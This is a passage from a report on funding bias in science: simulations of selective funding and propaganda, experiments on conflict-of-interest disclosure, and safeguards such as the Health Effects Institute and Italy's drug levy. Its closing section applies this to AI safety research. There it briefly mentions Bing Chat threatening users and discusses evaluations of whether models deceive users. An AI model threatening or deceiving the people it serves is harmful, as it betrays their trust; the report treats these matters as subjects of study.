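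Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. If every researcher used the same method, the funding had no effect, because the company had no basis for choosing among them. Differences in method caused some errors even without the company. Because the simulated researchers can't feel grateful or afraid, the result shows that selection alone can produce the bias, but not how often it does so in practice. The simulated researchers also never question one another's methods, whereas real cardiologists eventually ran the trial that settled the matter.

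Public funding can add to the bias, because a public body that supports the most productive researchers will tend to support those whom the company has already made productive. In the invented example, suppose a public funder can pay for 100 more papers. If it funds two each from the researchers who already have three, the share of papers reporting harm falls further, to 30%. If it ignores company-funded papers when judging productivity, all 100 researchers look equally productive, so it funds one paper from each and the share rises to 40%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations. They also note that many of the industry-funded heart researchers had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

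### How true results can mislead policymakers

A company may be able to influence policymakers without funding any research, by selectively passing on other people's results. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this using a model with scientists, policymakers and a propagandist. The scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one, and share their results with one another. The policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and run no tests, but each listens to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every study and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

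All these studies are real and competently done. Yet in many runs the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

In one of the paper's settings, 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one success. By chance, about five of the 20 studies will have more failures than successes, and together those five have a surplus of about 16 failures. Policymakers' beliefs in this model depend only on the difference between the successes and failures they hear about. A policymaker who listens to ten scientists hears a surplus of about 10 successes from them and 16 failures from the propagandist, and so moves towards the wrong answer. Listening to all 20 scientists raises the surplus of successes to about 20, which outweighs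 the 16 failures, and the policymaker slowly learns the truth.

Part of the effect arises because the policymaker counts some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Without double counting, the policymaker who listens to ten scientists would hear 10 surplus successes against about 8 surplus failures and would slowly get the right answer. Weatherall and colleagues count the repeats deliberately, because hearing something repeatedly makes it more persuasive. They report that the propagandist is weaker without double counting but can still succeed.

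Small studies help the propagandist a great deal. If scientists test this treatment on 1,000 patients in a single study, there is less than a 0.1% chance that failures will outnumber successes. If they split the same patients into 100 studies of ten, failures will outnumber successes in about 26 of the studies. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a company that runs its own studies by the usual methods and publishes only the ones it likes, and found that its best strategy was always to make the studies as small as possible.

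More scientists do not necessarily help either. If policymakers can listen to only a few of them, extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more results that point the wrong way by chance. Journalists can have a similar but milder effect. When a simulated journalist reported one study from each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the studies.

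The policymakers in the model update their beliefs correctly on each result but treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. A real official who knew that a tobacco company had chosen the studies would discount them, which is presumably why companies prefer to work through groups that look independent. The model can't establish how much selective sharing delayed action on smoking, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians for that part of the argument. It does show that the usual way of measuring the funding effect, counting conclusions by funder, would miss a company's influence if the company only promoted independent studies.

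### Reciprocity and self-serving judgement

Money may also change people's minds, though neither model requires it to. One psychological explanation is reciprocity, the urge to return a favour. Many professional rules forbid doctors to accept large gifts from drug companies but allow pens and coffee. Katz, Caplan and Merz (2003) object in *All Gifts Large and Small* that even gifts of negligible value can influence people.

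Another explanation is self-serving judgement. Dana, a psychologist who reviewed the research for the US Institute of Medicine, concludes that people who stand to gain from a particular finding unintentionally favour it when they weigh the evidence.

In a bargaining experiment in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they negotiated a settlement for real money. When the volunteers knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. The incentives were the same in both groups, so the difference suggests that knowing their side while reading changed how people interpreted the evidence. Researchers who know who is funding their study are in much the same position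 when they interpret the data.

People can also rationalise taking industry money. In a randomised trial, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein asked 301 trainee doctors about gifts from industry (Medical Xpress, *Research*, 2010). About 22% of the control group found gifts acceptable, compared with 48% of those first reminded of the sacrifices they had made for their training. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers also suggested that hardship might justify accepting gifts, although most of the trainees rejected that justification when asked about it directly.

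These experiments are good evidence that such biases exist and that people don't notice them. But the participants were negotiating or giving opinions about gifts, not analysing data, and nobody has randomly assigned company grants to scientists to see whether their findings change. It is therefore unclear how much of any measured funding effect comes from altered judgement and how much from selection.

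### The size of the effect in each field

The table brings together the main estimates. The percentages are the shares of sponsored and other studies with the outcome in the second column.

| Research | Outcome counted | Sample | Sponsored and other | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | "Not harmful" | 106 reviews | 94% and 13% | Relative risk 7.0 |
| Drugs and devices (Cochrane) | Favourable efficacy result | 25 papers, each comparing many studies | Pooled | Relative risk 1.27 |
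| Drugs and devices (Cochrane) | Favourable conclusion | 29 such papers | Pooled | Relative risk 1.34 |
| Psychiatric drugs (Oostrom) | Drug's measured advantage | 509 trials | Same drugs, different sponsors | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Sugary drinks (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | "Insufficient evidence" | 18 review conclusions | 83% and 17% | Relative risk 5.0 |
| Sugary drinks (Schillinger and colleagues) | No link to obesity or diabetes | 60 trials and reviews | 96% and 3% | Relative risk 32.7 |
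| Red meat (López-Moreno and colleagues) | Favourable or neutral | 44 trials | 100% and 27% | Relative risk 3.75 |
| Meat (Teimouri and colleagues) | Favourable | 401 articles | 69% and 9% | Relative risk 8.0 |
| Nutrition overall (Chartres and colleagues) | Favourable conclusion | 340 studies | Pooled | Relative risk 1.31 |
| Bisphenol A (vom Saal and Welshons) | No effect at low doses | 130 animal studies | 100% and 8% | Relative risk 11.9 |

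Social media has no row because Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted ties and topics, not conclusions.

The figures in the last column measure different outcomes, so they don't rank the fields by how corrupt they are. A null result, for example, is a success for a soft drink maker but not for a drug company. Oostrom's figure is also on a different scale and can't be compared with the others.

As in the nutrition studies, the results of the independent studies limit how high the relative risk can go. For passive smoking the ceiling is 7.5, and the measured figure was 7.0. For bisphenol A and red meat, the measured figures equal the ceilings. If two-thirds of independent drug trials are favourable, the ceiling for drugs is only 1.5, so the measured 1.27 is a larger effect than it looks.

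Subtracting one share from the other gives a gap of 93 percentage points for Schillinger's drink studies and 92 for bisphenol A, although one relative risk is nearly three times the other. For drugs, again assuming that two-thirds of independent studies are favourable, a relative risk of 1.27 means a gap of about 18 points. The drug effect therefore still seems smaller than the others, but by a factor of about five rather than 25.

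### Why reviews and conclusions may show larger gaps

Reviewers have more room for judgement than the authors of a trial, who can move only so far from their own numbers.

*Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) examined reviews of drugs and devices. Reviews by people with financial conflicts were 1.98 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11, from 411 reviews). Their numerical results were no more favourable (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.62 to 1.14). This fits the idea that the bias enters through the wording, but the second figure comes from a single study of 124 reviews and is compatible with a small difference in either direction. The conflicted reviews also tended to have weaker methods, which is not true of sponsored drug trials.

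The effect looks smaller still when researchers compare trials of the same treatment. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined evidence from 264 meta-analyses, each pooling trials on one question. They divided the treatment's odds ratio in commercially funded trials by its odds ratio in the other trials, so a result below 1 means the commercial trials made the treatment look better. The overall result was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no difference.

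This result is compatible with the larger gaps in the table if much of the bias comes from the choice of question. A company that tests its drug against a placebo will usually get a favourable result, but so would anyone else who ran that trial, and comparing trials that ask the same question removes this advantage. The result fits less well with Oostrom's finding, which also came from comparing similar trials, though psychiatric trials may be easier to influence than most.

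But room for judgement can't fully explain why the gap was wider in the reviews of tobacco and soft drinks. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues studied conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, all of which depend heavily on their authors' judgement. Documents with financial conflicts were only 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device as those without (interval 1.09 to 1.44), about the same as the effect on trial results.

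### What goes with a large effect

The most likely explanation for why the bias is larger in some cases is that the research threatens a product already on sale. Cigarettes, soft drinks, meat and bisphenol A were all on the market when independent researchers began to report harm. Companies selling such products have a lot to lose and can defend themselves with studies that find no effect. They can also usually find researchers whose methods tend to produce that result, as the bisphenol A dispute shows. Drug companies have less choice of methods because regulators want positive evidence from patients.

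The sponsor's control over the work also seems to matter. Nejstgaard and colleagues separated studies that looked only at who paid from studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial. The ratio was 1.06 in the first group and 0.88 in the second, which means commercial trials exaggerated the treatment's effect by about 12% where the funder could interfere, and apparently not at all when trials were classified by funding alone. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the two groups covered different sets of trials and the result needs confirmation. Evidence from the tobacco industry's research centre is consistent with this result, since executives chose more useful projects than outside reviewers did.

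These features tend to occur together. A company whose product is under threat is also likely to closely control its research, and researchers mostly measure funding effects where a public dispute has already made them suspicious. About ten comparisons are too few to show how much each feature contributes to the bias.

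## Safeguards that have been tried and how they performed

Bias in sponsored research seems to grow with the sponsor's control over it, so safeguards should work best when they reduce that control. Disclosure, the most common safeguard, tells readers who paid for the research and relies on them to discount the findings by about the right amount, but it does not reduce the sponsor's control.

### How disclosure affects advisers

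Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that hope with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 student participants were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess.

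Estimators used an adviser's suggestion to guess how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, estimators saw a note under the suggestion disclosing this.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
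|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, compared with the adviser's own private estimate | +$0.82 | +$3.32 | +$7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.00. Their guesses were significantly less accurate than those of estimators who did not know about the conflict. They also earned less, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

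Students in the experiment tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion could be closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people estimated more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Sah later repeated the study and again found that advice was more biased when advisers disclosed their conflict. The effects on recipients were mostly too weak to detect, but in the two studies combined, recipients lost money when the adviser disclosed.

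Cain and his co-authors proposed two reasons disclosure makes advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who "has been warned", an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report follow-up studies of both. Of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear of sounding implausible. Participants also judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

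The broader theory of moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people more willing to do a bad one, has mostly failed to replicate. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), including Moore, repeated a random sample of experiments covering 25 findings. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the repeats, and 20% of the repeats showed the opposite. The sample did not test disclosure, and warning a client is a different excuse from having done a good deed. The result weakens one explanation for the advisers' behaviour, but Sah replicated the behaviour itself.

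Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three sets of these experiments and argues that they made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback after each round could show the other player that the adviser had lied. In another, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever the client chose to impose sanctions. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the objection is sound, because a sponsored scientist who picks a dose or comparator that suits the sponsor can nearly always defend the choice and may sincerely believe in it.

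Concern for their reputations might also restrain scientists. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to lose, and found that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse. But these studies all used games or short scenarios, so it is unknown whether researchers who declare a sponsor then write more generous conclusions.

### How readers respond to disclosure

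A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a man who offered ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took the lottery, 42% chose it, although they trusted him less. Passengers did not want to imply that he was biased or to cost him his bonus.

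In one experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser personally disclosed a conflict of interest, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it. A printed funding statement is closer to third-party disclosure, so the effect of personal disclosure matters much less for a scientist reading a journal alone than for a patient whose doctor mentions a referral fee.

Journal readers may discount industry-funded research too much, too little or at random. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 physicians abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour (low, medium or high) and in funding (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none mentioned). The physicians recognised the more rigorous trials, but they were less willing to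 believe and act on industry-funded trials, even when these were large and well designed.

Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by this because they thought rigour should matter more than funding. They were only partly right, because the sponsorship effect in drug trials remains after reviewers check the usual signs of rigour. Some extra doubt about a well-designed industry trial is therefore reasonable, but a funding statement doesn't show how much. A doctor who discounts every sponsored trial by the same amount will trust the honest ones too little and the rest too much.

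Two European experiments found that disclosing company funding had little or no effect on doctors' trust in a study. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners abstracts of real company-funded trials. Naming the company and listing the authors' ties lowered confidence by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, with an uncertainty interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an invented antipsychotic trial. They gave it an average of 4.64 out of 10 when company funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it was not. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed, scoring 8.0 out of 10,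 that a drug company can influence a study's results.

The results may differ because each French and Dutch doctor read a single abstract, while Kesselheim's physicians read several and could see that the funding varied. Loewenstein and colleagues similarly found that people barely discounted a single piece of conflicted advice. They discounted it more when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if the conflicted advice was clearly biased and both pieces arrived together. Someone reading the only trial of a new drug can't make this kind of comparison.

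Disclosure is still worth having, because nobody could measure a funding effect without it. But it depends on authors reporting their ties fully and honestly, and more than half of the social media articles with company ties did not disclose them. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that disclosure should not replace efforts to remove the conflict itself.

### Contracts that guarantee the right to publish

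A contract can bar the sponsor from suppressing results. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, had no such protection when the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid her to compare it with cheaper versions. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. She found the drugs equivalent, and in 1995 the company used the consent clause to stop an article that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had accepted. The journal did not print it until 1997.

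Many universities now refuse research contracts that give the sponsor control over publication. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 US medical schools for a 2005 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether the results were published. But 41% would let the sponsor forbid researchers to share the data after the trial, and half would let it write the first draft, so a researcher's right to publish did not necessarily prevent company staff from writing the article.

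Good contracts also give researchers access to the full data and control of the analysis, and they limit how long the sponsor can delay publication to check for confidential information. These clauses take effect after the sponsor has chosen a question and a researcher. The academics in Meta's election project had the final say over their papers, but Meta could reject experiments it considered unfeasible. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company biases the whole field by deciding whom to fund, without suppressing anything.

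A contract clause that gives researchers the right to publish one study does not guarantee funding for the next. Robert Winkle lost his contracts after he began testing heart drugs more rigorously, and such a clause would not have saved them. Pre-registration has the same limit, because the sponsor can still choose what to register.

### The Health Effects Institute

When companies fund research through an intermediary, the intermediary can choose the projects instead of the company. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up in 1980 to study air pollution. Its founding chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. HEI says it typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the industry.

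The federal grant record on HigherGov, a site that tracks government awards, describes how HEI works. HEI writes a five-year plan after consulting its sponsors and others, then asks researchers to compete for money on particular topics. Outside experts assess the applications, and a research committee picks the winners. The board of directors reviews how the committee chose before giving final approval. When a study is finished, a separate review committee writes a commentary on the report's strengths and weaknesses, and HEI publishes the two together.

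All the members of both committees work at universities, according to HEI's *Annual Report 2025*. The sponsors don't choose the scientists or edit the findings, but they can still influence the research topics because they help identify the needs that the plan reflects.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) earned much of its reputation by reanalyzing the Six Cities study. In 1993 researchers at Harvard reported that adults in the most polluted of six US cities had a death rate 26% higher than adults in the cleanest, after adjustment for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one, based on American Cancer Society data, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results and demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it gave the data to HEI instead.

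HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, who had not worked on the original studies. The team first checked the data against the original records and reproduced the published figures. It then tried other statistical models and added variables that critics thought might explain the deaths. The estimated effect rose from 26% to 28%. The team also found complications, including a stronger effect among less educated people and an association between deaths and sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. HEI published the results in 2000.

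Both sides had good reasons to accept the answer. Vehicle makers had paid for the institute, so they could hardly claim that the EPA controlled it, nor could the EPA claim that the industry did. Neither had picked Krewski's team. The team had also seen the raw data and tested the critics' own explanations, which left the critics less to object to. Whether a reanalysis settles a dispute or prolongs it can depend on who chooses the analyst. In the diesel exhaust studies, the industry's own consultants did the reanalysis, and the positive result disappeared.

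Some members of Congress were not persuaded and kept demanding the data. In 2021 the EPA adopted a rule to give less weight to studies whose data are not public, but a court soon struck it down. HEI's account of its own success is naturally favourable, but Michaels, a persistent critic of industry science, also called HEI a good model in his talk to the National Academies, because its two sources of money balance each other's biases. He wants polluters to pay for research without controlling it.

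The balance between EPA and industry funding at HEI now looks less secure. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributed about $5.3 million in both years. The EPA's total of $7.4 million was still larger than the industry's, but only because it included $5.1 million for energy research. In September 2025, the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year.

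The balance also depends on the two funders having different aims. The record of the new grant lists it under agency goals that include "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". A government that shares the industry's aims is a weaker counterweight than one trying to regulate it, even if each still pays half, though the listing does not mean that the EPA will interfere.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

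In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president was Derek Yach, who had helped negotiate the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. On paper the foundation was independent. It had its own board, set its own research agenda and promised grantees freedom to publish.

Most public health bodies were not persuaded. The WHO said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either. In early 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take its money. The tobacco treaty already required governments to protect health policy from the industry, and critics remembered the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had also looked like independent funders.

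Critics had a more specific reason for doubt because Philip Morris International was selling heated tobacco as a less harmful replacement for cigarettes, and Yach already favoured helping smokers switch to such products. The company did not need to interfere with any grant if it had applied selective funding to a whole institution, by choosing a foundation whose agenda suited it.

The long pledge also did not guarantee the foundation's funding. The company later reduced its payments, and in 2023 it and the foundation ended the arrangement with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation said it would take no more tobacco money and renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024.

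The boycott shows that the foundation failed to win trust, but it is not evidence that its grantees' research was wrong. If switching does help smokers, some of that research could be valuable whoever paid for it. A boycott can also weaken the research it targets, since the funder has fewer good applicants to choose from when the leading schools stay away.

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

A compulsory levy takes away the sponsor's choice of whether to pay. Under a law passed in 2003, drug companies in Italy must give the national medicines agency, AIFA, 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors. The money funds both treatments for rare diseases and independent research. AIFA first called for research proposals in 2005, and outside scientists helped assess the applications.

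The agency asked for studies that companies had little reason to fund, such as direct comparisons of existing drugs, treatments for rare diseases and research on side effects. In its first three years it supported about 150 studies with roughly €80 million. The average of about half a million euros per study was a small fraction of what a late-stage company trial costs, so the levy could fill gaps in the evidence but not replace the industry's trials.

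One of the larger trials, ShortHER, tested whether nine weeks of the drug trastuzumab worked as well as the usual year in about 1,250 women with breast cancer. The manufacturer would gain nothing from showing that patients needed less of its product. The trial could not establish that the shorter course was as good, although the shorter course caused fewer heart problems. The result partly suited the manufacturer, which is some reassurance that a fund outside the industry's control does not simply produce findings against the industry.

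The weak point of a levy is the government that runs it. AIFA's calls for proposals became irregular after 2009, and companies kept paying in years when the agency issued none. Politicians can also redirect the money or favour certain topics.

### Features of the arrangements that worked

| | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Italian levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EPA and more than 20 companies | One tobacco company, until 2023 | All companies that promote drugs to doctors |
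| Commitment | Five-year federal grants, plus industry contributions | A 12-year pledge, later reduced | Required by law |
| Who chooses projects | Academic committee, then the board | The foundation | The medicines agency, with outside reviewers |

Having more than one funder helps if the funders want different answers. Six tobacco companies shared the cost of the study of Japanese wives, but this didn't make it more independent because all six wanted the same result. HEI had a stronger arrangement because one of its funders regulated the others.

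Money committed in advance protects researchers from losing their income over an unwelcome finding, but only if the commitment is hard to withdraw, as when a law requires it. If the company can renegotiate its pledge, the grant-maker still has a reason to please the company.

The evidence is strongest for having someone other than the sponsor choose the projects, because the Center for Indoor Air Research awarded two kinds of grants that can be compared directly. The choice of subjects also needs protection from the sponsor, since even an independent committee can only pick among proposals on the subjects it is given. Of the three arrangements in the table, only the levy gives the choice of subjects to a body that the industry does not fund voluntarily.

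Open data lets others check a result. Where privacy or commercial secrecy rules out publication, the best available substitute may be to give full access to a team that neither side has chosen. The Six Cities data were never fully public, and the reanalysis worked because such a team could see everything. This kind of access still can't reveal a study that the sponsor never commissioned.

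## How far the evidence carries over to AI safety research

Nobody has measured a funding effect in AI safety research, so anyone who expects one is arguing by analogy with other industries, usually tobacco.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for research on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for medical research. Tobacco companies began funding outside scientists in 1954, when sales were falling and the public was learning that smoking was linked to lung cancer. Technology companies announced ethics programmes and research centres in the late 2010s, as their reputations declined. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, paying academics helped tobacco companies look responsible, gain influence over universities, steer which questions researchers asked and find sympathetic experts for disputes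 over regulation. They give examples of technology companies benefiting in the same ways, and argue that industry money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

Researchers who compare technology companies to tobacco companies do not accuse them of deliberate manipulation, because the proof against tobacco companies came from files released in lawsuits, and nobody has comparable files from technology companies. This only partly weakens the analogy, since selective funding can bias a field without any plan to mislead. Google itself has treated funding as a reason for doubt, questioning a campaign group's critical work because the group had money from Oracle, a rival.

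The analogy also requires researchers to depend on the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was traceable, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The number with some tie rises to 32 if student funding and past jobs are included. But a student internship ten years earlier counts as a tie, and another 16 professors had published too little information to classify. The share with direct funding was also 58% among all AI professors (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies singled out people who write about ethics.

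Industry ties are less visible in the funding of papers than in researchers' careers. Most papers at leading AI conferences acknowledge no company funding, and Gnewuch and Ruas found that public and nonprofit bodies were still the main funders.

AI also differs from tobacco as a product. O'Connor and Callender (2026) point out in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that cigarettes were clearly known to cause lung cancer by the mid-twentieth century, and tobacco companies paid to obscure this. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that many people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. An AI developer that doubts a danger may be right, but ambiguous evidence also leaves more room for judgement, which can make a funding effect larger.

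Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues could not see how funding might sway research. The tactic is understandable, but a gut reaction is not evidence that the comparison holds. Drug companies are a fairer comparison in some ways, since, like AI companies, they sell useful products with real risks. The funding effect is also smaller in drug trials, with a relative risk of 1.27, compared with 7.0 in research on passive smoking.

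*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues worry that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could delay regulation in the same way. They point to a 2024 article by 17 researchers that made such a call without disclosing that five of them had company affiliations. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies.

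This was a clear failure of disclosure, but it does not show that the article was wrong. Independent academics have made similar arguments, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who makes them as one camp. A doctor who told Congress in 1965 that the evidence on smoking was too weak to act on was ignoring strong data, whereas someone who says the same about an AI catastrophe that has not happened may be describing the evidence accurately.

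Casper and colleagues make a better argument in the same article, one that applies regardless of anyone's motives. If companies hold much of the evidence, waiting for evidence before regulating rewards them for withholding it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI regulations to make companies produce and share information about risks.

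### Which findings help a developer

Tobacco companies nearly always wanted the same answer, that smoke was harmless. An AI developer gains from a finding that its model is safe, but other findings can also help it. Evidence that a danger is real but that the developer's own methods can manage it supports continued development and makes those methods look necessary. Evidence that a model is powerful can attract customers and investors, even if the power is dangerous. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) partly because it makes the technology seem "world-historically powerful". This is speculation about motives, and a company might also fund such work because its staff are worried.

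These mixed interests could hide a funding effect. Suppose developers want to hear that their models are honest, but also that they are highly capable. The invented figures below are the numbers of assessments that answer yes:

| Question | Developer-funded | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model deceive its users? | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Could the model carry out a serious cyberattack? | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
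| Both questions together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

A count of how often each group "found a danger" would show no difference, even though the money had shifted the answers to both questions. Researchers would have to decide for each question which answer suits the developer, and they may disagree on some. For example, a finding that a model is good at hacking could both impress customers and delay the model's release.

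### Reasons to expect a larger or smaller effect

Several features of AI safety research could make the funding effect larger than in medicine. The field has few funders, and some of the main donors may still hold shares in AI developers. An evaluator that offends a developer could also lose access to its unreleased models. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move into company laboratories and back, so researchers may be assessing a future employer. Readers will often not know about these ties. Philosophers increasingly write about AI, and O'Connor and Callender describe the norms for disclosing conflicts in philosophy as "basically non-existent".

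Other features of AI safety research should make the effect smaller. Few people can afford to repeat a large drug trial, but many AI tests are cheap, and anyone with suitable computers can run them on a model that its developer has released for download. A researcher who exaggerates such a model's safety risks embarrassment when others repeat the test. Outsiders already do a lot of testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected 248 sources that assessed models after release, and 211 of them came entirely from third parties.

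But outsiders can't check everything. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders did thorough work on bias and offensive content, but needed information from the developer to assess energy use or data labelers' working conditions. For a closed model, which runs only on the developer's computers, outsiders may also be unable to repeat a test after the developer changes or withdraws the model.

Many safety researchers also held their opinions before companies paid them. Strauss and colleagues trace research on alignment to earlier philosophical work on existential risk. Having formed their opinions earlier gives some protection against researchers telling a sponsor what it wants to hear, but not against selective funding, because a developer can choose which worried researchers to fund. Someone who thinks better training methods can solve the problem is a more attractive grantee than someone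 who thinks development should stop, though both may be sincere.

### Slanted verdicts or a narrowed choice of questions

In AI safety research, industry funding seems more likely to limit which questions researchers study than to bias their answers. Other researchers can sometimes expose a biased answer by repeating the test, but they may never notice that a study was never done. A developer can also leave a question unfunded without asking anyone to do anything wrong.

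The available evidence fits this. Strauss and colleagues found few papers on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none up to March 2025 on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. By then, lawsuits already alleged that such relationships had led teenagers to harm themselves. Researchers have since begun to close this research gap with large experiments on emotional reliance.

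Reuel and colleagues scored reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party studies. This exaggerates the difference, because the team found third-party studies by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The trend over time is more informative, because developers reported less about environmental costs after 2023 even though they had shown earlier that they could measure them. One person at a developer said that companies don't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

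However, these are developers' own reports, and Strauss and colleagues grouped research by employer, not by funder. University researchers neglected high-risk uses nearly as much as companies did, so money from developers may not be the main cause of that neglect.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) suggest reasons besides developer funding why researchers neglect studies of human subjects. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Across disciplines, the researchers thought they should use such studies more than they did. Their biggest obstacles were lack of time and funding. One estimated that a proposed study of people working with AI would cost $300,000, while another estimated that computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper. Technical researchers also valued human studies less than social scientists did. Even if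 developers stopped funding outside researchers, many would probably still run automated tests and neglect how chatbots affect people.

Conclusions can still be slanted when they depend on judgement and few people have access to the model. An evaluator might accurately report every test of an unreleased model and still be generous in calling its safeguards "adequate".

### Whether the research would exist without the money

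The strongest defence of developers' support is that much of the research would not otherwise exist, and that a somewhat biased body of research is better than a much smaller one. For example, outsiders needed OpenAI's help to study unfinished versions of o3, and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project paid for extra grants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critical of industry influence, accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not get elsewhere and helps their ideas reach real products.

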